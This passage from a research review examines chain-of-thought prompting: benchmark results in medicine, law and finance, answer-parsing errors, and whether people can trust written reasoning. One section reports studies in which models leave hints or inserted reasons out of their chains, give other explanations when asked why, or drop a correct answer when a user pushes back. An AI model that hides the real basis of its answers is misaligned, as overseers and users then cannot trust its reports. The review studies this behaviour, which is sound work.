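(750 − 512)² / (750 + 512) = 238² / 1,262 ≈ 44.9.

If a flip were equally likely in either direction, this figure would exceed 3.84 in 5% of experiments and reach 44.9 in about one in 50 billion. Chance therefore cannot explain the loss, but the test does not show what caused it.

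The table's totals also don't match the accuracies that Sadanandan and Behzadan report. Its first row adds up to 2,261 correct direct answers (54.1%), and its first column to 2,023 correct answers with chain of thought (48.4%). Both percentages are about 6.5 points above the reported ones. Moving 270 questions from "right both times" to "wrong both times" would correct both totals without changing the number of flips, so the error may be there. Either way, accuracy is 5.7 points lower with chain of thought.

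One possible cause of the loss is the 256-token limit on every response, which is enough for a single letter but not always for a discussion of four options. In the paper's main example of a chain that backfired, a baby has white patches in the mouth and the correct answer is D, candidiasis. The chain starts with option A, tuberculosis, which it describes as rare in children. It then rejects option B but reaches the limit before getting to D, and the software recorded the answer as A.

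Sadanandan and Behzadan scored unreadable outputs as wrong. These made up 1.4% of direct answers and 2.1% of answers with a chain. Even if all the extra unreadable outputs contained the right answer, they would explain only 0.7 of the 5.7 points lost. Scoring them as wrong makes the loss look larger, so the higher rate for chains makes the finding less conservative, although Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that it makes the finding more conservative.

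The low rate of unreadable outputs is weak evidence that the software recorded answers correctly, because it took the first valid letter it found. A chain that opens with "A) Tuberculosis" counts as a readable answer of A even if the model never reached a conclusion. An error of this kind reversed a finding in the first draft of Kurtulush's paper. The recorded answers lean towards A, as they would if this error were common. A was correct for 32.2% of the questions, but the software recorded it for 45.9% of direct answers and 52.3% of answers with a chain.

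As a rough calculation, suppose the software recorded some of the chains as A whatever they concluded, and the rest were as accurate as direct answers. If the remaining chains gave A as often as direct answers did, the software misread about 12% of the chains, which would lower accuracy by 1.8 points. If they gave A only as often as it was correct, it misread about 30%, which would lower accuracy by 4.6 points. Misreading could account for anything from a third to four fifths of the loss. It could also account for none of it, because MedGemma is strongly biased toward A even without chains. It gave A 76% of the time when the prompt included three solved examples and asked for direct answers. Rerunning the test with a higher limit and reading the last stated answer would settle the question.

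Some of the chains contained reasoning errors. In one, the model was asked which drug treats acute gout. It correctly described colchicine as effective for flare-ups, but then brought in side effects and chose allopurinol, which the paper describes as contraindicated during an attack. The model got this question right when it answered directly.

The effect also reversed when the prompt contained three solved examples, with accuracy rising from 35.7% with direct answering to 40.8% with chain-of-thought prompting. Direct answering without examples was still the most accurate of these prompts, at 47.6%.

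### Reordered options, answer probabilities and voting

Sadanandan and Behzadan also reordered the answer options, using the direct prompt. MedGemma's answer changed on 59.1% of questions on average. Its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.3% when they shuffled the options at random and to 20.2% when they moved each option along by one place.

These figures are hard to believe, because guessing would score 25% and a model with some medical knowledge should not score 20.2%. In another experiment in the same paper, the model answered 1,000 of the questions with the options in four different orders and averaged 45.1% per order. After the software translated the letters back to the original options, the average agreement between orders was 70%. The first experiment may have compared letters without translating them, so a model that correctly followed an answer from B to C would be marked as having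 changed its answer and as being wrong. Accuracy held steady at 47.6% when the researchers swapped only the wrong options, which fits this explanation. MedGemma is clearly sensitive to the order of the options, but the 70% agreement is a better guide to how much. No reordering test used chain-of-thought prompting, so these results don't show whether written steps would make the model more or less sensitive.

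The most accurate method ignored the written answer and took whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability of being the model's first token. It scored 51.8%, 4.2 points more than direct answering, and chose each letter almost exactly as often as that letter was correct. Under greedy decoding, a model that starts its reply with a letter writes the most probable one, so the two methods should nearly always agree. The gap suggests that many direct answers started with something else, or that the prompts differed. Either way, it shows that the way answers were read from the model's output affected the direct scores too.

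A majority vote over the four orders scored 49.0% on the 1,000 questions, compared with an average of 45.1% for a single order. Voting requires four runs per question, but it also shows which answers depend on the order, and a system could pass those to a person. The researchers also planned to test voting over several sampled chains but report no result for it. That comparison would have been more useful for chain-of-thought prompting, given how much self-consistency helped in 2022.

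### Contracts and court decisions

Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, compared GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and seven open models with 3 to 9 billion active parameters. In CaseHOLD, one of the tasks, the model reads part of a court opinion with a citation removed and picks the holding (the legal rule the cited case established) from five options. In ContractNLI, another task, it reads a contract clause and a statement and decides whether the clause supports, contradicts or does not mention the statement. The table shows how many points accuracy changed when models went from direct answering to chain-of-thought prompting, on 500 questions per task.

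| Model | Choosing the holding | Contract clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −37.2 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-A3B | −32.0 | +1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | −25.2 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −21.0 | +14.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −18.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | −17.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8.8 | −9.0 |
| Nemotron-9B | +0.6 | +43.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +19.2 | +14.2 |

Seven models lost between 8.8 and 37.2 points when choosing a case's holding. Vaddi suggests that they lost track of the multiple-choice format while writing out their steps, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku's training helped it avoid this.

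The software that read the answers may better explain the losses. As in the MedGemma test, it took the first valid label in a response, so it may have misread many of the chains. Almost none of the responses to this task were unreadable, but that doesn't rule out this error, because a misread response still yields a label. Averaged over three samples of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 27.7%, not far above the 20% it would get by guessing. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the same model and Llama-3.1-8B gained a few points from chain-of-thought prompting after Kurtulush corrected this kind of error. Picking a holding is a different task, and chain-of-thought prompting might hurt accuracy more there. Chains were also limited to 512 tokens, so some may have been cut off before naming an option. Until someone rereads the outputs, the losses are poor evidence that reasoning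 about case law makes these models worse.

The gain for Claude 3.5 Haiku also looks odd. With direct answering, Haiku averaged 34.3% on this task, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B averaged 57.7%. Something other than a lack of legal knowledge must have lowered Haiku's score, and asking it to reason step by step may have fixed the problem.

The largest gain on contract clauses, 43.8 points for Nemotron-9B, is easier to explain. With direct answering, the model averaged 10.1%, far below the 33.3% expected from guessing, because many of its responses contained no label that the software recognised. Vaddi attributes the gain to the chain-of-thought prompt fixing this. A stricter output format might have achieved the same at lower cost. The average gain on contract clauses across all nine models and three samples was 8.5 points, or 4.0 without Nemotron-9B.

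In a third task, models had to name every article of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state had violated. Average accuracy fell from 4.9% to 1.1% with chain-of-thought prompting, but both figures are too low for the models to be useful on this task.

### Financial text

Two studies of financial sentences reached opposite results, which may come from how each one decided what the right answer was. Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, used 4,845 sentences from financial news. Between five and eight people with a knowledge of finance had labelled each one as positive, negative or neutral for the company's share price. The models returned their answers in a labelled field, so the software did not have to search the chain for them. These accuracies are calculated from the published breakdown of answers:

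| Model | Direct answering | Short chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| o3-mini | 67.4% | 65.6% |

GPT-4.1's performance fell the most, largely because it began labeling sentences as good or bad news when people had labeled them neutral. The reasoning model o3-mini performed worst under both prompts.

Some of the answers marked wrong are defensible. One sentence reports that an airline's traffic rose by 3.2% and its capacity by 12.2%. The annotators all labelled this positive, as did GPT-4o when it answered directly. With a short chain of thought, GPT-4o inferred that the planes were flying emptier and labelled the sentence negative. Vamvourellis and Mehta point out that the labels reflect how people read the sentences, not what happened to share prices. The lower score therefore matters to a developer who wants to reproduce quick human judgements,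 but these labels are the wrong standard for judging whether a model's analysis is sound.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets*, Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues (2025) asked four models whether sentences from annual reports and earnings calls were positive, negative or neutral about a company's debt, earnings or sales. The models scored an average of 4.2 points higher when the solved examples they were given included reasoning than when they did not. Some of the sentences require comparing two figures, such as a debt ratio that fell from 65.1% to 59.0%, so written steps could well help.

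But the labels treated as correct came from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-pro. People who checked one company's earnings calls agreed with o3-pro's justifications more than 97% of the time, though they saw its label and argument before judging. Using a reasoning model's answers as the key may favour models that reason similarly. The sentences also came from only two companies. Vamvourellis and Mehta's study is the sounder of the two if readers treat it as a test of agreement with people.

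### Clinical tasks where the prompt helped

Chain-of-thought prompting did much better when the clinical task was to count. In *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) built tables from 50,000 real emergency visits to a group of New York hospitals. The models had to count the rows that met one condition, or filter the rows by several conditions and count those left. Each result comes from 1,250 tables, and the result for direct answering is given first.

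| Model | One condition | Several conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.6% to 77.6% | 49.4% to 77.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.4% to 70.4% | 46.1% to 85.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.0% to 72.3% | 35.2% to 73.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% to 42.4% | 21.9% to 35.8% |

These four models almost never returned a badly formatted answer under either prompt, so formatting cannot explain the gains. All four were also in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, where each lost between one and four points. Both studies used medical data, but going through a table row by row involves many more dependent steps than extracting a diagnosis from a note.

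Despite these gains, the models were still far from dependable. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest, which had only 25 rows. When the models instead wrote a short program to do the filtering, GPT-4o and both Qwen models were nearly perfect, although this test used just 50 tables per model. Llama-3.3-70B, which was the best at filtering with written steps, failed to return its program in the required format 98% of the time.

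Software also did better than written steps at medical calculations, such as estimating kidney function from a patient's notes. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to extract the values and left the formulas to programs that GPT-5.5 had written and tested in advance. This method was right in 86.7% of cases, 24 points more than the same model achieved with the best one-example prompt. The test was a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, a set of problems based on 55 medical calculators. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) describes the benchmark as mainly a test of remembering formulas and doing arithmetic, which a program can take over.

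In radiology, the evidence is mixed. The review *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes a study in which chain-of-thought prompting made ChatGPT better at converting pancreatic cancer reports into a structured form. Surgeons who used the structured reports judged more accurately whether a tumour was operable than surgeons who used the ordinary ones. This result shows that structured reports are useful, but not how much the prompt contributed to the surgeons' greater accuracy.

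*Implementing a Resource-Light and Low-Code Large Language Model System for Information Extraction* tested five open models on extracting facts from mammography reports. It compared a default prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that explained the classification tasks more clearly.

| Model | Default prompt | Chain of thought | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rombos | 72.9% | 76.3% | 85.3% |
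| Lamarck | 68.5% | 72.1% | 81.6% |
| Li-14 | 64.7% | 65.9% | 77.4% |
| Solar preview | 61.6% | 55.3% | 64.7% |
| Phi-4 | 59.2% | 49.8% | 65.0% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped three models a little and hurt the other two. Explaining the task properly helped all five, and for every model it did more good than asking for steps.

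## Whether the written steps can be relied on by their readers

A hospital or law firm may want written steps even when they do not make the model more accurate, because a doctor or lawyer can read them before accepting the answer. This check works only if the steps reflect, at least in part, how the model reached its answer and if readers notice when the steps are wrong. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately.

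Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what determined the model's answer. An unfaithful chain can still be a sound argument. If every step of a refund calculation is right, the refund is right, whatever went on inside the model. But a reader checking for bias or the influence of a planted instruction needs the chain to contain the real reason for the answer.

### Influences missing from the chain

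In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts that pushed models towards a particular answer. The models gave that answer and wrote chains that justified it without mentioning these features. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested reasoning models in a similar way, by placing hints to the answer in the prompt. According to Jia and Mu's summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. If a chain doesn't mention something, a reader therefore can't conclude that it played no part in the answer.

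Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the influence inside the chain instead and found that it can change the answer. They asked three open reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 lists had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the chain with a reason for leaving that item out. One version gave a mild reason, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudo-scientific groups, and the other declared a hatred of humans. The item appeared in over 99% of lists before the insertion and in only 7% to 44% after it, depending on the model and the reason.

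When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave some other explanation. They mentioned the hateful reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases and the mild one in 14.2% to 70.9%. These rates are somewhat too low because Hao and colleagues report asking the question after all 30,000 altered chains, including those where the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of lists after the mild reason and mentioned the reason in 35.3% of its replies. If all those mentions concerned lists without the item, it gave the reason for about 63% of such lists. For the hateful reason, the same correction only raises DeepSeek-R1's rate from 5.1% to about 7%. Asking a model afterwards to explain itself is therefore much less reliable than reading the chain, where the inserted sentence was visible.

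A model's final answer can also contradict a correct chain of thought. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) challenged models over eight rounds of conversation without giving them any new evidence. In one example, after the user asks "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B's chain still supports the right answer, but its final answer changes. Software that shows users only the final answer would hide the correct reasoning.

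### Errors inserted into the chain

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the steps before it by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or inserted mistakes, and found that models sometimes ignored the chain when giving the final answer.

Jia and Mu start with questions that a model has answered correctly in at least three steps. They alter one step, delete everything after it and make the model continue. Suppose a problem mentions 3 boxes and the altered step uses 7. The model may ignore the 7 and carry on with the right number, point out the mistake and correct it, or carry the 7 forward to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model carried the error forward. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The last model in the table is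 a small one that DeepSeek trained to reason like R1.

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma's ordinary accuracy on these benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it carried errors forward more often on the benchmarks that were harder for it. Jia and Mu conclude that the chain is "decorative" on easy tasks and determines the answer on hard ones. They see this as a problem for anyone who monitors chains, because on easy tasks the chain reveals little about the answer, and on hard tasks a wrong step has usually harmed the answer before a monitor can intervene.

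Calling the written steps "decorative" goes too far, because in tests by Sprague and colleagues they raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 67 points. In the altered-step experiment, the same model still reached the right answer on GSM8K in nearly 88% of cases, probably because it redid the calculation in the steps it wrote after the altered one. The experiment shows only that a single wrong step often doesn't decide the answer to an easy problem. A reader who finds a wrong step has a reason to check the answer but can't assume that the answer is wrong.

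It is also hard to distinguish ignoring an error from repairing it. Another language model sorted the continuations, and among those that didn't carry the error forward, the share it labeled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on its instructions. The share that carried the error forward is more reliable, although the original labels seem to overcount it on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample of continuations from that benchmark, human annotators put it at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. That was still higher than on MMLU (15%) or GSM8K (0%).

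Jia and Mu also attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to the difficulty of the task, and only 0.8% to the kind of error. This is hard to reconcile with their results on multistep arithmetic, where Gemma carried forward 64.5% of altered numbers but only 18.6% of misleading statements. The kind of error seems to matter a great deal when it affects the calculation itself. Gemma also carried forward 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through the chain, compared with 22.5% of those placed three quarters of the way through, which is a reason to read the early steps with particular care.

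Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested a wider range of models. They gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem, either intact or with one of five changes, and asked them to finish it. They tested each change on 100 problems. The table gives accuracy with the intact solution, then with the changed one.

| Change to the solution | Average of 13 models | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 |
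|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 96.4% to 78.4% | 96% to 61% | 98% to 73% | 99% to 92% |
| Different unit | 94.8% to 86.2% | 87% to 80% | 97% to 77% | 99% to 91% |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 96.4% to 93.5% | 90% to 73% | 97% to 99% | 98% to 98% |
| Missing steps | 95.2% to 93.0% | 92% to 89% | 97% to 97% | 98% to 98% |
| Irrelevant additions | 97.8% to 97.4% | 89% to 89% | 100% to 96% | 99% to 99% |

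Wrong calculations did the most damage, especially to small models. The smallest, Ministral 3B, fell from 80% to 22%. Larger models usually recovered, but their corrections would look very different to a reader. In one problem the inserted error was 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and corrected it, while Mistral Large announced a review of the solution and wrote the right number without mentioning the mistake. In another problem, GPT-4o-mini was given 42 + 14 = 54 and continued from 54.

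Two rows of the table are hard to interpret. Changing the units left the calculation valid (4 hours became 14,400 seconds, for example), and many questions didn't specify a unit, so some of the answers counted as wrong may have been right. The irrelevant additions were mixed into a complete solution, and the published example still contains the final answer, so high scores in that row may only show that models can copy a number. All the solutions came from the benchmark rather than from the models, so the test is closest to a system in which one model continues another's work.

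A model that keeps its answer after such a change may also be right to do so. In existing datasets of altered chains, Le and colleagues found that more than half of the single-step changes were too weak to justify a different answer. For instance, calling bacon a vegetable instead of a meat may not affect the answer. Studies that count every unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness will therefore exaggerate the problem.

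A right answer does not guarantee valid steps either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained a model only on valid, minimal solutions to artificial school mathematics problems, in which software can check every step. On problems like those in training, right answers nearly always had valid steps, and valid steps nearly always led to right answers. On the hardest problems, which required more steps than the training problems, 31.6% of the right answers had invalid steps. Checking this model's steps only on familiar problems would therefore have led readers to trust them too much on unfamiliar ones.

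### What people accept when they see the steps

Testing whether readers benefit from the steps requires an experiment in which some people see them and others do not. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of prepared responses from a fictitious model. Some responses gave only an answer, and others added an explanation, meaning any supporting detail. Explanations made people more confident and more likely to adopt the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. That last result is based on only three self-contradictory explanations out of the 12 given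 for wrong answers.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested real chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. High school graduates judged answers to entrance exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of the graduates could not solve. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

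| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The table in Palod and colleagues' paper does not support their conclusion that chains persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right. People who saw the full chain accepted many more right answers and almost exactly as many wrong ones, so the share of correct judgements rose from 53.8% to 60.4%. People accepted wrong answers at a higher rate only when they saw an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, and the difference was under four percentage points.

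Their concern is better supported by how people rated the chains. Participants who found a chain helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged only 55.8% correctly. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A chain that seems helpful is evidently a poor sign that the answer is right. The summaries are relevant because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of their models' reasoning rather than the chain itself, as Palod and colleagues point out.

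Visible reasoning can also lead people to neglect what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) asked 752 participants to predict whether job candidates had been hired. Participants decided alone, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and then decided again. In the second half of the experiment, they also received a rating of each candidate's personality and learned that the model did not have it. In that half, they agreed with the model 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning.

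The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points among people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 among those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 among those who saw extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues interpret the smaller gains as a sign of over-trust. But part of the difference may arise because visible reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half, leaving less room for improvement. The result is most relevant to workers who have information the system lacks, such as a nurse who has spoken to the patient.

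One sizeable experiment has tested professionals, and the steps helped them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked without a model. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the steps were 12.2 points more accurate than those without a model, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

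GPT-4 itself got 16 of the 20 diagnoses right when it wrote the steps, instead of 15, so some of the advantage came from better advice. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the correctness of the advice in a regression, and the steps still had an advantage. On the cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with steps and 89.6% with the short output, but the difference was not significant.

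Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the steps helped radiologists recognise bad advice, but the figures support this only in comparison with the list of five suggestions. When the first suggestion on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it at least 63% of the time, compared with 30.4% for a wrong diagnosis with steps. With the short output, they followed 25.0% of wrong diagnoses when the little explanation it gave was correct, and 30.6% when it was not. The steps seem to have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct advice. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any of the groups, so the radiologists' review did not improve on its answers in these cases.

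### Which errors readers notice

People notice some kinds of error in a model's chain much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral judgement each, consisting of a picture, a short scenario, a model's chain and its verdict. The researchers left some chains intact and inserted one error into each of the others. People reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the intact chains.

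Missing steps are hard to notice because nothing in the text looks wrong. Language models also struggle to notice them, which matters to developers who want a second model to check the first. Six models caught 30% to 68% of the missing steps and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. When the researchers told a model to look specifically for missing steps, it caught 90% but also flagged half of the intact chains. Some errors can't be detected from the chain alone. For example, if a clinical chain presents a past illness as a current one, a doctor would have to check the patient's notes to find the error.

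People who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who read an intact chain, with averages of 4.08 and 4.21 on a seven-point scale. Those who reported the error averaged 3.30. This doesn't prove that noticing the error changed their minds, since someone who already disagrees with a verdict may look harder for mistakes.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains, and people reported errors in 50.4% of those with hedged wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording. These averages appear to include the intact chains, because they are well below the 58% average for the three kinds of error. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, so confident wording probably does lead people to miss some real errors.

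The layout of the steps also affects how well people spot errors, and people don't necessarily prefer the layout that serves them best. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats with 50 participants recruited from university classes. With plain chains of thought, participants located 95.5% of the inserted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct chains. With a format that states a plan and then carries it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, yet more participants named it as their favourite. Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so 95.5% probably means 21 errors out of 22, and the exact figures would change in a larger study.

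Readers may find errors more easily in an interactive format than in plain text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 participants looked for errors in mathematical solutions. They detected 73.5% of the errors with a standard chain and 85.6% with an interactive graph of the same reasoning, and they were about seven seconds faster with the graph. None of these three studies had a group that saw only the answer, so they show which errors and formats are easier to check, but not whether showing the steps is better than hiding them.

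### A fluent wrong chain and a bare wrong answer

Zhao and colleagues warn that "fluent nonsense" can do more harm than an answer that is plainly wrong. To test this, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the same wrong answers with and without a chain, and compare how often people act on them. They would also need to include right answers, because showing the chain may still be worthwhile if it leads people to accept a few more wrong answers but many more right ones. They would also have to measure how much harm the resulting mistakes do, since a count of accepted answers leaves this out.

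Kim and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that explanations increase reliance on wrong answers, but their explanations were supporting details for factual answers, and many were not step-by-step reasoning. In the two experiments that used chains of thought, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the chain as without it. In the hiring experiment, people agreed with the model more often when they could see its reasoning, but the published agreement rates do not separate right recommendations from wrong ones.

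The experiments with chains of thought are too small to rule out a harmful effect. Palod and colleagues collected about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group. They would have needed about 1,500 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 54% to 59%, and more if each person's judgements tend to be similar. None of these experiments measured how much harm the accepted mistakes would have done to a patient, a client or an employer.

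## What developers do and what they are told

Developers over-rely on chain-of-thought prompting if they count on it to make a system accurate or robust without checking that it does, however often they use it. A team that puts the instruction in every prompt may have tested each one and seen a gain, while a team that uses it only in the prompt that decides refunds may have added it because a blog post recommended it. Public code is fairly good evidence of how often developers use the technique, but much weaker evidence of whether they test it.

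### Step-by-step instructions in public code

*Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) collected 57,640 different prompts from Python programs on GitHub. The prompts usually contain gaps that the program fills with the user's text. GPT-4.1 checked each prompt for 12 prompting techniques. The table shows how often some of these techniques appeared, as a share of all the instances GPT-4.1 found.

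| Technique | What the prompt does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Role assignment | Gives the model a role, such as an expert doctor | over 45% |
| Structured output | Asks for a format that software can read | 12.9% |
| Steps set by the developer | Lists the subtasks, such as finding all the names and then linking them | 10.34% |
| Sections | Divides the prompt under headings | 7.83% |
| Sample outputs | Shows what an answer should look like | 3.34% |
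| Steps left to the model | Tells the model to break the task down itself | 0.56% |

Chain-of-thought prompting is a separate category from both kinds of task breakdown in the table. It includes prompts that ask for steps in words and prompts that put a "reasoning" field before the answer in the output format, but not prompts that ask for an explanation after the answer. Basmov and colleagues rank steps set by the developer third, so the share for chain-of-thought prompting must be below 10.34%.

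The 10.34% figure for chain-of-thought prompting is a share of techniques, and one prompt can use several. Assigning a role accounts for over 45% of techniques, so even if every prompt assigned one, there would be fewer than 1/0.45, or about 2.2, techniques per prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting would then appear in fewer than 0.1034 × 2.2, or about 23%, of prompts. The limit is probably nearer 13%, because a separate breakdown of the prompts into about 395,000 instructions contains only about 32,000 that assign a role.

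The boundary between the categories is blurry, though. If a developer tells the model to find all the names and then link them, the model may well write out both steps, producing a chain of thought. Even allowing for this, most prompts in the collection probably don't ask for written reasoning, so the technique is less of a default in public code than its reputation suggests.

GPT-4.1's labels seem accurate enough to support this conclusion. Basmov and colleagues checked 1,200 of its decisions about whether a technique was present and found that 98.5% were right. None of the 18 errors concerned chain-of-thought prompting. The percentage makes the labeling look somewhat better than it is, because at least four fifths of those decisions must have been that a technique was absent, which is usually easy to see.

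The sample has larger problems. It covers only public Python code that uses OpenAI's chat interface or LangChain, a popular toolkit for building programs around language models. It leaves out companies' private code and most prompts for agents that work in long loops. An abandoned student project counts as much as a product with a million users. Basmov and colleagues removed duplicates, so a prompt that appeared 580 times counts once. They did not analyse changes over time, so it is unclear whether developers have dropped the instruction since reasoning models arrived.

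Question answering, general text generation, information extraction and summarising make up over 48% of the tasks in the collection, while mathematics accounts for about 1% of the subject areas. The largest chain-of-thought gains came from mathematics, so they are a poor guide to most of these prompts. Some prompts outside mathematics will still involve calculation, particularly those for finance and data analysis.

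About 73% of the prompts contain at least one constraint, such as a length limit or a ban on extra text, and nearly 14% contain five or more. Li and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost every model they tested worse at following such constraints. A developer who adds this instruction to a constrained prompt has reason to check the format of the answers as well as their content.

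### Signs of testing

A prompt in a public file doesn't show what its author did before saving it. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) came closer to showing this by following prompts through successive versions of the same programs. They chose 1,568 projects with at least 50 stars (users' bookmarks), ten contributors and six months of activity, and found 1,262 prompt changes in 243 of them.

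Developers mentioned only 21.9% of these changes in their commit messages, the short notes saved with each change to a program. Some gave a purpose, such as getting GPT-3.5 to write questions in the correct format more reliably. Others were just "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts".

Developers may test a prompt change without documenting the test. A developer could try a new prompt on 200 saved questions and describe the change only as "Tweak prompts". Without a record of the test, whoever inherits the program can't tell whether a step-by-step instruction fixed a measured problem or came from a tutorial, or whether the reason for it still holds after a switch to a newer model.

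Tafreshipour and colleagues also report that some changes introduced contradictions into the prompt, and that models' responses often failed to match what the developer intended. This is better evidence of weak testing, since running the new prompt on a few examples should have exposed many of these failures. However, the evidence covers prompt changes of every kind, and the records end in August 2024, before reasoning models were common. The study also found that most changes happened while developers were adding features, but this finding is less reliable because the best earlier methods for sorting changes by purpose were right only about 51% of the time.

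Both research teams used chain-of-thought prompting themselves. Tafreshipour and colleagues used it to find contradictions in prompts, and Basmov and colleagues had GPT-4.1 explain its reasoning before deciding whether a prompt used a technique. Basmov and colleagues checked samples of the results by hand and revised their instructions, so they had good grounds for trusting the labels. They did not report how accurate the labels would have been without the reasoning, so their checks don't show whether it helped. Counting the prompts that use chain-of-thought can't distinguish between checking the results and testing whether the technique improved them.

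Researchers would need to ask teams what they tested, or see their test records, to estimate what share of developers over-rely on chain-of-thought prompting. Public code doesn't contain this information.

### What model providers advise

OpenAI's advice depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* covers an ordinary model, one that does not reason first, from April 2025. It recommends chain-of-thought prompting as an effective way to break problems into manageable parts, though the prompting costs more and makes responses slower. OpenAI suggests starting with a basic instruction to think step by step, then making it more specific based on the model's failures. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* likewise says that the company's ordinary models benefit from more explicit directions on how to do a task.

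For reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, also from 2025, OpenAI gives the opposite advice. Its *Reasoning best practices* tells developers to "avoid chain-of-thought prompts" because these models already reason internally. It warns that asking them to think step by step may not help and can sometimes hurt. This broadly agrees with the Wharton report, in which the instruction changed reasoning models' accuracy by about three points in either direction.

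Many later models let the developer switch reasoning off, so either set of advice can apply to the same model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*, OpenAI suggested prompting GPT-5.1 to work more carefully when its reasoning was off. The sample instruction, to plan extensively before each tool call, begins with the same words as the one for GPT-4.1.

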